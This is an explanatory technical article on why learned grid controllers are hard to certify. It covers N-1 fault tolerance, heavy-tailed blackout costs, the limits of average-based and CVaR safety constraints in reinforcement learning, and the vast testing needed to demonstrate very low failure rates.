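# Learned controllers in power grids and other critical infrastructure: fault tolerance, rare failures and the limits of average performance

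## How a power grid tolerates faults, and what a learned controller would do in it

A learned controller is a computer program that acquired its rule for choosing actions through training. Traditionally, an engineer would have written the rule by hand. Researchers have trained such programs to run power grids, cooling plants and chemical processes, mostly in simulation and mostly by reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error learning. Many work well in ordinary conditions, but operators of critical infrastructure (the systems whose loss endangers lives or halts an economy) still seldom let one act alone. They worry about failures that are too rare to turn up in ordinary testing and severe enough to outweigh years of good service. It is hard to say what evidence would show that a controller will not cause such a failure. The power grid is a good place to look for an answer because its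 engineers have planned for broken equipment for decades.

### Balance, limits and cascades

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power plants to the substations where local networks take over. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report on a 2003 outage that struck an area of some 50 million people, briefly explains why this is difficult. Grids store little of the electricity they carry, so plants must produce it at the instant customers use it. The frequency of the alternating current (60 cycles a second in North America, 50 in Europe) drops when production falls short of demand and rises when production exceeds it. Large deviations can damage turbine blades. At very low frequencies, automatic equipment starts load shedding, cutting off blocks of customers to save the rest of the system.

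Power divides among all the connected paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, which is a path's opposition to alternating current, so no one can send it down a chosen line. A line with half the impedance of its neighbour carries twice the flow, whether or not it has the capacity. Each line has a thermal limit because current heats the metal, which stretches and sags, and a line that sags too far can short-circuit into a tree. Voltage must also stay within limits. If it falls too low, it can collapse uncontrollably, and if it rises too high, the current may arc through the insulation. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), reduces the operator's duties to keeping lines within their thermal limits, keeping voltage in a safe range and balancing generation with load.

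A cascade is a chain of outages in which each loss overloads or disconnects further equipment. For example, a heavily loaded line might sag on a hot afternoon and touch a branch. Protective equipment disconnects the line, and the power it carried immediately shifts to parallel paths, in proportions that no operator chose. If this pushes one of those paths over its limit, it heats, sags and is disconnected too. Later outages can follow much faster than lines heat up, because falling voltage and swings in power cause healthy equipment to disconnect itself. The network may eventually break into islands, each with too much or too little generation for its demand.

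### Three layers of control

Protection relays are the fastest defence. A relay measures current and voltage at one piece of equipment and opens the circuit breakers when the readings cross a preset threshold, typically within tens of milliseconds. It has to be that quick because instability can develop within a few cycles of the current, each lasting about 17 milliseconds. But because a relay works from local measurements, it may disconnect an overloaded line to protect it even when losing that line harms the rest of the grid.

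Automatic control works over seconds to minutes. Voltage regulators on generators adjust reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that sustains electric and magnetic fields and so helps maintain voltage. Automatic generation control adjusts the output of power plants to follow demand. Engineers designed these feedback loops for narrow tasks.

Human operators make the decisions that can wait minutes or hours. They monitor the network from a control room, simulate equipment failures, and choose a remedy when a simulation shows a problem. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's law on running transmission systems, allows them to return a line early from maintenance, adjust transformers, change the network's topology, alter the output of power plants and, as a last resort, manually disconnect customers.

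Most research on learned grid controllers aims at this slowest layer. In the simulator the field mostly uses, the controller acts once every five minutes. In a real grid, the relays and the automatic loops would keep working underneath it and would also react to its mistakes.

### The N-1 criterion

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep working when one or more of its parts fail. Grid operators apply this idea through the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to stay within its operating limits after the loss of any single component. A grid can fail this test even when every line is currently within its limit, because the criterion applies to the state the grid would be in after a loss.

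In a simple example, three identical lines connect a group of power plants to a city, and each line has a limit of 100 megawatts (MW). Because the lines are identical, they share the flow equally.

| Power sent to the city | Flow on each of three lines | Flow on each remaining line after one fails | N-1 criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 MW | 60 MW | 90 MW | passes |
| 200 MW | 67 MW | 100 MW | passes, with no margin |
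| 240 MW | 80 MW | 120 MW | fails |

At 240 MW, each line runs at 80% of its limit. Losing any one of them puts the other two 20% over their limits, and if one of those then drops out, the last line is left with the whole 240 MW. Together the three could carry 300 MW, but the criterion lets the operator use only 200 so that the grid can tolerate a fault. Leaving a third of the capacity idle is expensive, which accounts for much of the interest in cleverer control.

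A grid can fail this test even when the remaining lines have enough total capacity. Suppose three parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 200 MW in total, and the third has twice the impedance of the other two. The flow divides into 80, 80 and 40 MW. If one of the low-impedance lines fails, the other carries 133 MW and the high-impedance line carries 67 MW. The first is heavily overloaded while the second has a third of its capacity free, although together they could carry 200 MW if somebody could control how the flow divides.

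The test also applies again after every loss. In the 180 MW case, the two surviving lines are within their limits at 90 MW each, but a second failure would put 180 MW on a single line. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, operators in North America had at most 30 minutes after a loss to return the system to a state where it could withstand the next-worst single loss. In this case, they would have to restore the failed line or cut the flow to 100 MW.

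European operators must simulate a list of possible losses, called contingencies, at least every 15 minutes. The results determine which state the system is in. It is in the normal state if it would stay within limits after any listed contingency, counting the remedies available. It is in the alert state if it is within limits now but some listed contingency would break them despite those remedies, and in the emergency state if a limit has already been violated. Lines tolerate a modest overload for a short time, so the 240 MW case could still count as normal if 120 MW lay within that temporary allowance and the operator had a remedy ready that would work before the allowed time ran out.

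The requirement that a grid withstand any single loss (N-1) has deliberate exceptions. The European Commission's regulation suspends it during switching sequences and while operators prepare a remedy, and generally exempts cases with purely local consequences. What counts as a "single" loss also depends partly on how events are classified, since one lightning strike can take out two lines on the same towers. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, the simultaneous loss, for one reason, of components that were supposed to fail independently. Some operators therefore run parts of their grids to withstand two concurrent losses (N-2), and the European rules add such combinations to the list of losses to plan for when weather makes them significantly more probable.

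The contingencies on these lists are losses of equipment. A learned controller that orders the wrong breaker to open, or several in a row, is a different kind of fault. The margin that N-1 preserves may absorb one such error, but the criterion does not guarantee this. The closest existing rule concerns special protection schemes, which are automatic responses that an operator designs for particular emergencies. It requires the operator to work out beforehand what would happen if the scheme malfunctioned.

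### Reliability as a number

Other industries state how often a dangerous failure may happen. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electrical and programmable equipment, sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, level 1 means between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 means between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. For a function that operates only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard uses the probability of failure on demand instead. In a safety case, engineers may not claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in eleven years, for a control system that was not itself built to the standard.

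The strictest figure, 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, is roughly one failure in 114,000 years of continuous running. According to *Control systems*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), this is the lowest rate that anyone can claim for a high-integrity system in continuous or frequent use.

Aviation arrived at the same number separately. European guidance for large aircraft, reproduced by the training company Sassofia (2024), limits the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this limit comes from a goal of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could kill, and dividing 10⁻⁷ among them gives 10⁻⁹ for each. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B*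 defines the probability as a fleet average, which is the number of times the failure is predicted to occur over the operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

Under the same European aviation guidance, designers should also assume that any single component may fail on any flight, however improbable the failure. This is similar in intent to the N-1 criterion.

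Grid operation rests mainly on deterministic rules such as N-1, and has no single failure-rate limit comparable to the 10⁻⁹ used in aircraft certification. Operators consider probability when deciding which contingencies to list, but the grid must survive every listed contingency, no matter how often it occurs. Two grids can therefore both satisfy N-1 and face quite different risks of blackout if one is exposed to more storms. This is awkward for the designers of a learned controller, because the rules specify which equipment losses the grid must survive while the controller is in charge, but not how often the controller itself may go wrong.

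### What the controller would decide

Learned grid controllers take two kinds of action. Redispatch changes the planned output of power plants to relieve an overloaded line. A topology action switches lines in or out, or reconnects equipment inside a substation, which changes where power flows.

Topology actions are less intuitive than redispatch. Suppose two plants of 90 MW each feed one substation, from which two lines run to a city. Each line has a limit of 100 MW, and the second has twice the impedance of the first. Inside the substation, plants and lines attach to a busbar, a shared conductor. With everything on one busbar, the 180 MW divides into 120 and 60 MW, which overloads the first line. With redispatch, the operator turns the two plants down by 30 MW in total and pays for 30 MW from another plant nearer the city. The first line then carries exactly 100 MW. With a topology action,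 the operator splits the substation across two busbars so that one plant feeds each line. Both lines then carry 90 MW, and neither plant changes its output. But if one of the lines fails after the split, the plant connected to it has no route to the city, and reserves elsewhere must replace its 90 MW.

Topology changes cost far less than redispatch. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that academics built with European grid operators, describes them as virtually free because they only require someone to activate a switch remotely. Redispatch disturbs plant owners' schedules, can raise fuel bills and may oblige the operator to compensate renewable producers. However, the paper also mentions a debate about how often switches can operate without wearing out, and European law requires operators to weigh the risk that a topology change will itself cause a failure or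 a short circuit.

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule that maps what the controller observes to an action. In *RL2Grid*, the observation includes each generator's output, the demand at each load, and the status and loading of the lines. The action is either one topology change from a fixed list or a set of adjustments to generator output. Training happens in a simulator because an untrained policy acts more or less at random. *RL2Grid*'s simulator builds on Grid2Op, which the French transmission operator RTE developed.

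At each training step, the simulator supplies an observation and the policy picks an action. The simulator then works out the new flows, moves five minutes ahead and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. *RL2Grid* adds up three weighted terms: a fixed bonus for keeping the grid running, a term that grows with spare line capacity and turns negative when lines are overloaded, and a deduction for redispatch costs and energy losses. A run lasts a simulated month, or 8,000 to 9,000 steps, unless the grid collapses first because demand goes unmet or part of the network becomes separated. The controller's survival rate is the share of steps it completes.

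The policy is usually a neural network. Over a great many runs the training algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely. What it tries to maximise is the expected return. From a starting state *s*, this is

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring: weather, demand, equipment failures and any randomness in the policy itself. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a common choice, a reward one day ahead (288 steps) has about 6% of the weight of an immediate one. A collapse enters the sum as the rewards that the controller no longer earns, plus whatever penalty the designer attached, and it counts in proportion to how often it happens.

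### Why operators want help

Wind and solar output varies with the weather, and the best sites are often far from the cities that use the power. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) identifies this as the main source of new strain on transmission lines. In the Netherlands, according to projections cited by van der Sar and colleagues, energy consumption will grow by 30% between 2024 and 2033, while the share of controllable sources will fall by about 40%. Operators are losing the plants they can most easily turn up or down while power flows are becoming harder to predict.

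Operators also work from finer forecasts than before. At RTE, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, described a move from looking ahead in three-hour steps to 15-minute steps, and said that operators no longer had the computing time to study every contingency at that resolution. In 2024, a working group of CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, completed a review of machine learning in grid operation. The group listed data overload and the growing mental load on operators among the problems that machine learning might ease.

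The number of ways to configure a substation roughly doubles with each added connection. A substation with two busbars and seven connections (four lines, two generators and a load) has 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, because each connection can attach to either busbar. Half are mirror images of the other half, which leaves 64. The formula in *RL2Grid* excludes nine of these, chiefly those that would leave a generator or load on a busbar with no line, and gives 55. A substation with seventeen connections has around 65,000 configurations, and Marchesini and colleagues report substations with more than that in their larger test grids. The largest of those grids has 186 lines, so checking 65,000 configurations of one substation against the loss of each line would take about 12 million power-flow calculations for a single moment, even with the rest of the network unchanged.

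Even in a small grid, the number of possible action sequences grows quickly with their length. The 14-substation network that Zetto and colleagues use has 405 possible topology actions, or 203 without mirror images, and those 203 give more than eight million sequences of three. Conventional optimisation does not avoid this problem, because optimising over every topology action is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all cases in a manageable time as the grid grows. Published methods simplify the problem by allowing only a few substations to split, ignoring voltage, or considering the grid at a single moment. Operators rely on experience and on configurations that have worked before, and van der Sar and colleagues consider topology changes an underused remedy.

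A trained policy avoids most of this computation when it is used, because the trial and error took place during training. Omnes and colleagues made this argument for learning, and it is sound as far as speed goes. But an operator who simulates an action against the contingency list gets a reason to believe that the action is safe in the present state of the grid. If a policy skips the simulation, the only evidence that its action is safe is the policy's record in training and testing, unless somebody runs the check afterwards.

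Grid operators have mostly asked for learned systems that advise people rather than act by themselves. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the grid operator for most of Texas, presents learned systems in the control room as decision support, where the system recommends an action and a person accepts or rejects it. If that person has fifteen minutes, they can simulate the recommendation before acting on it, but in a fast-moving emergency, when the help would be most valuable, there may be time only to accept or reject it.

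## Why a good average can hide dangerous episodes

An operator with no time to simulate a recommendation has to go by the controller's record, and that record is usually an average. Training aims at an average too, the expected return. Suppose an episode, meaning one run from start to finish, earns G when nothing goes wrong and, with probability p, also contains a failure costing L. Without the discount factor, the expected return of a policy π is then

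J(π) = G − pL

The failure affects the objective only through pL, its probability multiplied by the loss it causes. One chance in a million of losing 5 billion euros therefore counts exactly as much as a certain loss of 5,000 euros. A grid operator may feel quite differently about the two, and so want to maximise something other than the average. In practice, even someone content to judge a controller by its true average will find that average very hard to measure.

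### An illustrative blackout

A hypothetical controller saves 1,000 euros an hour but has a 10⁻⁶ probability each hour of causing a blackout that costs 5 billion euros. The expected blackout cost is 5,000 euros an hour, so the controller loses 4,000 euros an hour on average.

Suppose an operator tries the controller for 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. The probability of no blackout is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 99%, and the trial then shows a profit of 10 million euros, or 1,000 euros an hour. In the other 1% of cases there is a blackout, and the trial shows an average loss of about 499,000 euros an hour. Neither result is close to the true average, a loss of 4,000 euros an hour.

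The controller in the example would break even if its blackout probability were 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, or one blackout in about 570 years. It actually causes one every 114 years on average, so it loses money. The chance of going ten years without a blackout is 92% with this controller and 98% with one that breaks even, so an operator who sees no blackouts in that time has little evidence about which of the two it bought.

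### Why training gives so little signal

If each training episode covers one hour of operation, the same controller fails in one episode per million. A training run of 300,000 episodes has about a 74% chance of containing no failures.

An obvious response is to raise the penalty for a blackout. To see why this does not help, consider how a common family of training algorithms, called policy-gradient methods, adjusts the controller. From a batch of N episodes, the algorithm computes

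g = (1/N) × Σ R(τᵢ) ∇ log π(τᵢ)

where R(τᵢ) is the total reward in episode i and ∇ log π(τᵢ) is the direction in which to change the network's weights to make that episode's actions more likely. The blackout penalty is part of R(τᵢ) only in episodes that contain a blackout. If the batch has none, the size of the penalty makes no difference to g.

Even when some episodes fail, a larger penalty L does not make the expected loss pL easier to estimate. The natural estimate is the share of episodes that failed, multiplied by L. Its standard deviation, as a fraction of its mean, is about 1/√(pN), which does not depend on L. With p = 10⁻⁶ and 300,000 episodes, the standard deviation is about 180% of pL. Reducing it to 10% would take about 100 failures, or 100 million episodes. A single failure with an enormous penalty can also outweigh everything else in its batch.

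Longer episodes help. If each of the 300,000 episodes lasted a simulated month, as in *RL2Grid*, training would cover 25,000 years and contain about 200 such blackouts, provided the simulator reproduced whatever causes them. But it would take about 2.6 billion control steps. Gao, Zhou and colleagues trained their controllers for ten million steps in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They also found that samples of severe safety violations become rarer as training progresses, so a controller has fewer of them to learn from as it improves.

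Designers can also penalise warning signs such as overloaded lines, which are much more common than blackouts. The reward in *RL2Grid* already does this. The method works as long as the chosen signs appear before the disaster. A controller that opens the wrong breaker on a lightly loaded grid may give no such warning.

### Blackout sizes are heavy-tailed

In the example, every blackout cost the same. Real ones vary so much in size that their average cost is itself hard to estimate. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, found that the sizes of North American blackouts over 15 years had a power-law tail. This means that, above some minimum size, the probability of a blackout larger than x is roughly

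P(size > x) ≈ k x^(−α)

The exponent α is called the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1, a blackout twice as large is half as likely. But under an exponential distribution, the largest blackouts would be so unlikely that nobody would expect to see one.

In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (2016), Carreras, Newman and Dobson repeated the analysis with 22 years of records. When blackout size was measured by the demand disconnected, α was about 0.98 for the western grid and 0.82 for the eastern one, though the eastern data fitted a power law poorly. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) cites similar findings for Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. In the European data, the power law described only the largest failures, which made up about 15% of all failures when size was measured by energy not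 supplied.

With α at 1, blackouts between 1,000 and 10,000 MW contribute as much to the average as those between 100 and 1,000 MW, because they are a tenth as frequent but ten times as big. The larger blackouts account for a greater share of the total cost because they also last longer. Carreras and colleagues assumed that cost grows with size to the power 1.5, and estimated that western blackouts above 1,000 MW carry about 12 times as much risk (probability times cost) as those between 100 and 1,000 MW. If cost is simply proportional to size, the ratio is closer to three. These are rough estimates, and adding one hypothetical blackout of the whole western grid to the records raises the first ratio from about 12 to 55.

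The same data show that a short record can be misleading. The western grid had about five blackouts a year above 100 MW, with a mean size of about 1,500 MW and a standard deviation of 4,500 MW. In two years out of three, the year's average would be below 1,000 MW, understating the true mean. It would fall within 500 MW of the true mean only 15% of the time. Even after 50 years of observation, the estimated mean would have a standard deviation of 280 MW.

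Newer data from local distribution networks look much the same. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) estimated customers' costs at five US utilities and found α at or below 1 for four of them. If costs have no upper limit, a distribution with α in that range has an infinite mean, and the sample average doesn't converge as more data are added. Real blackouts do have a limit, so *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) capped the worst case at a month without power for every customer. Even then, for at least three of the five utilities, averaging the customer minutes lost in large events took at least 100 times as many events as averaging their logarithms, so if two years of data were enough for the logarithms, the plain average would need at least 200 years.

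How heavy the tail looks also depends on how event size is measured. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) reports that, at one utility, α was 1.3 for the number of outages in an event but 0.83 for customer minutes lost. A test that counts failed lines could therefore understate how heavy the tail is for customers.

In *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) dispute that α is below 1, arguing that estimates focused on the largest blackouts clearly point to a finite mean. They attribute the heavy tail of blackout sizes to the heavy tail of city sizes, because the shortage in a disconnected part of the grid depends mostly on its largest city. Carreras and colleagues attribute it to the way grids evolve as operators and engineers respond to growing demand and past blackouts. The dispute matters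 less when testing a controller, because sample averages still converge very slowly for α between 1 and 2, where the mean is finite but the variance is infinite (again without a cap).

Both explanations also suggest that a better controller could leave the worst risk in place. In Nesti and colleagues' model, upgrading the network lowers k but leaves α unchanged. Carreras and colleagues warn that some measures against small blackouts can make large ones more likely, sometimes after a delay. A learned controller could conceivably have this effect if it relieved everyday overloads so well that the operator began to run the grid closer to its limits.

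### Constraints on the average, and CVaR

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually keep safety out of the reward and measure it separately. Each step has a cost c, which is zero unless the controller breaks a safety rule, and the cost of an episode is the sum C = c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T. Constrained reinforcement learning then solves

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where R is the episode's total reward and d is a cost budget. This prevents a large enough reward from buying any amount of danger. Many algorithms handle the constraint by maximising

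E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

and raising the multiplier λ whenever the average cost exceeds the budget.

But the constraint still applies to an average. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. Any other policy with an average cost of 10 would have the same effect on λ.

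Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst stated fraction of cases. For the worst fraction q,

CVaR_q(C) = (1/q) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − q to 1

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed. To estimate CVaR₀.₁ from 100 episodes, one sorts them by cost and averages the ten most expensive. In the example this gives 100, against a mean of 10.

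### Measuring the worst tenth

Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard algorithms on simulated robot tasks and measured both the mean and CVaR₀.₁. In the navigation tasks, a robot has to reach a goal or press a button in a space scattered with hazards. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, each step adds to the cost for every safety rule the robot is breaking, and the budget is 25. They ran each finished policy for 100 episodes, with a new layout every time. Only the simplest task, PointGoal1, has results for all five algorithms:

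| Algorithm | Average return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

The three algorithms with "Lagrangian" in their names use the multiplier λ, while CPO and FOCOPS build the constraint into each policy update. CPO's average cost was 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, more than five times the budget. On two harder tasks, the worst-tenth cost ranged from 246 to 455. Across all three tasks, it ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

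CPO's result is the clearest case of a good average hiding a bad tail, but it was the only one of nine combinations of algorithm and task to meet the budget even on average, and its return was very low. In a later experiment on the PointPush1 task, two policies had average costs of 8 and 20 over all episodes and 76 and 204 over the worst tenth, and both had returns of about zero. In these navigation tasks, most of the policies that looked safe on average barely did the task.

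Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways of tightening the constraint, in 38 training runs on two of the navigation tasks:

- They trained a second network to predict whether a violation lay ahead. In most variants, the controller pursued reward only where the prediction was favourable and otherwise tried to reduce the danger.
- They added the unspent part of the budget to the controller's observations and replaced the reward with a penalty once the budget ran out.
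- They tied λ to the costliest recent episodes, or to the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation.
- They trained a network to predict the whole distribution of future cost for each action, and penalised actions according to its upper end.

None of the four approaches worked. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and often rose. Each configuration was trained only once, so the details are uncertain, but all four approaches failed in the same way. This may be because the hazards lie in places the robot has to pass through to do its task, though the experiment did not isolate this cause.

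The results were different in four locomotion tasks, where simulated robots earn reward for moving forward and incur a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. OQ-SAC, a method that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, kept the worst tenth of episodes within the budget of 25 in every training run on three of the tasks. On the fourth, it did so in four runs out of five, and the worst tenth had a cost of 28.3 in the other run. On the HalfCheetah task, the worst tenth had zero cost under OQ-SAC but averaged 597 under SAC-Lagrangian. OQ-SAC penalises the upper end of predicted cost and explores optimistically, but removing either feature still gave safe policies on the two tasks where they tried it. Ordinary algorithms could also keep the worst tenth within budget when trained to a stricter average, such as 5 or 10 instead of 25, though only single runs support this.

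Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's episodes were within budget. On one navigation task, only 7% of its episodes were both safe and high in return. The explanation is plausible but not well tested, since every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation. Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 41, 82 and 177, while return stayed nearly constant. But with two hazards it was 116, although 94% of episodes were within budget.

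A power grid may be more like the navigation tasks, because much of the saving comes from running lines close to their limits, where a fault also does the most damage. Experiments with constrained agents on simulated grids test this better than any analogy with robots.

### Training on the tail

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, offers a way to estimate events rarer than those in the sample. One picks a high threshold and looks only at how far costs exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, if the threshold is high enough, the excess y approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

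P(excess > y) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. Fitting the curve to the moderately bad cases gives an estimate for worse ones.

Gao and colleagues' algorithm, EVO, fits this curve to episodes with above-average cost, then uses it to estimate a high quantile of cost and requires that quantile to stay within the budget. It also reuses the most extreme samples more often during training and supplements them with reweighted data from earlier versions of the policy. Gao and colleagues report far fewer violations than with algorithms that constrain the average. However, they typically fitted the curve to only about 20 samples, which is very few to extrapolate from.

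*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares costs with a reference distribution instead of fitting the tail. The designer chooses this distribution to represent acceptable costs. During training, the algorithm calculates how far the costs of recent episodes depart from it and derives an upper bound on the risk. The algorithm updates the policy to increase reward while the bound is low enough, and only to reduce cost when it is too high.

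Late in training on PointGoal1, 98.7% of SteinGate's episodes were within the limit, compared with 98.8% for EVO and 25.8% for CPO. Among the episodes within the limit, the average return was 9.8 for SteinGate, 3.7 for EVO and 19.2 for CPO. Greater safety therefore reduced the return by about half with SteinGate and four-fifths with EVO, relative to CPO.

This looks much better than what Tetteh and Fleming found on the same task, but the results do not necessarily conflict. Tetteh and Fleming did not test SteinGate or EVO, and they trained for a tenth as many steps. The measures also differ, because the share of episodes within the limit does not show how far the others exceed it. If the remaining 1.3% of SteinGate's episodes had a cost of 200 each, the worst tenth of all episodes would average at least 26 and exceed the budget. SteinGate discards this information by clipping every cost above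 the budget to the same value. That may be reasonable when all violations are equally unacceptable, but it would give a brief local outage over the limit the same weight as a national blackout.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, trained a controller to minimise the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases. The controller trades shares to offset the risk of having sold a stock option. One version estimated the average loss in those cases directly from simulated price paths, and another used extreme value theory. In ordinary conditions the two versions had the same average loss. On 3,000 simulated paths selected because the option's payoff was in its top 0.1%, the average loss was 17.49 for the direct version and 10.03 for the one using extreme value theory. The second version still did better when they cut the training data from 400,000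 paths to 50,000, of which only about 50 fall in the worst 0.1%.

This is encouraging, but their method does not carry over directly to blackouts because it assumes that ξ is below 1/2. A power-law tail with index α corresponds to ξ = 1/α, so α would have to be above 2, and every blackout tail index quoted above is below that. If α is 1 or less, CVaR is infinite unless something caps the cost. Even with a cap, Carreras and colleagues consider CVaR too variable to be useful for blackouts, and Ahmad and Dobson conclude from their utility data that it "cannot be applied". A quantile, as used in EVO, stays finite however heavy the tail, but it does not reflect how high costs go beyond it. Averaging the logarithm of the cost is also stable, but it treats an increase from 5 million to 50 million euros the same as one from 500 million to 5 billion, which makes it a questionable objective for training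 a controller.

### From one in ten to one in a million

Even where CVaR is well behaved, the worst 10% of episodes includes far more than the rare failures that matter most here. In a million episodes, the worst tenth is 100,000 episodes, so CVaR₀.₁ averages a one-in-a-million failure with 99,999 others.

In the blackout example, with each hour as an episode, the true CVaR₀.₁ is a loss of about 49,000 euros an hour, which would be a much stronger warning than the average loss of 4,000. But the operator has to estimate it from the same 10,000-hour trial, and there is a 99% chance that the worst thousand hours in that trial are all profitable, at 1,000 euros each. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained on the worst 0.1%, which is still a thousand times more common than one in a million. Estimating the worst millionth directly would take many millions of episodes.

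Extreme value theory could in principle help estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe, if the catastrophe is a more severe version of something that happens often. Engineers may well be able to use the sizes of ordinary overloads to estimate the chance of an exceptional one, but not the chance that a controller will disconnect a healthy line because a faulty sensor has produced a combination of readings that never occurred in training.

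## How much testing a very low failure rate requires

The direct way to measure how often such a failure happens is to run the controller for a long time and count the failures. If there are none, the calculation is simple.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails in any given hour with probability p, independently of every other hour. The probability that it gets through n hours without failing is

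(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A clean record lets the operator rule out any value of p that would have made such a record very unlikely. With a threshold of 5%, the largest p that remains satisfies e^(−pn) = 0.05, so

p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n failure-free hours, then, the 95% upper bound on the hourly failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit | Time for 100 units in parallel |
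|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ an hour | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ an hour | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ an hour | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

The controller in the blackout example broke even at 2 × 10⁻⁷ blackouts an hour. To show that a controller does better than that, an operator would need 15 million hours, or about 1,700 years, without a blackout.

These figures are minimums. A single failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. A controller that only just meets its target will probably fail the test, because the test is designed to give it only a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. Even one with a tenth of the target failure rate has only a 74% chance.

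### Two arguments from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered ordinary software in a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single test unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 units tested at once would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

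They then asked whether debugging could reduce the testing time. Reliability growth models fit a trend to a program's failure rate as engineers remove its bugs, and predict the rate after the latest repair. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

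Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why testing has diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so those that remain cause failures increasingly rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

They also put the testing problem in Bayesian terms, which gives the operator something more useful than a bound: the probability that the system will keep working. An observer starts with a belief about the failure rate λ and updates it after t₀ hours without a failure. If the observer initially treats all values of λ as equally plausible, the probability of surviving a further t hours is

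t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failing therefore has an even chance of running that long again without a failure. After the 10,000-hour trial in the blackout example, the probability of another ten years without a failure would be about 10%. This starting belief is very pessimistic, and Littlewood and Strigini conceded that it was unrealistic. But a more optimistic one has to come from somewhere other than the test. In their example, an observer sees 1,000 failure-free hours and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of lasting a million. Under one typical starting belief that leads to this conclusion, the observer already thought the system had a 46% chance of lasting that long before the test began.

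A development method's good track record provides only limited evidence that its next system will be reliable enough. If all n systems built with the method so far have met their reliability targets, and the observer had no prior view of the method, the probability that the next one will do so is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, which leaves one chance in twelve that the new system misses its target.

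### What people have argued since

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their earlier conclusion still valid, but objected to readers who had taken a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ from it, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. They also suggested treating careful design and proof mainly as evidence that a program has no dangerous bugs at all, and only indirectly as evidence that its failure rate is below some number.

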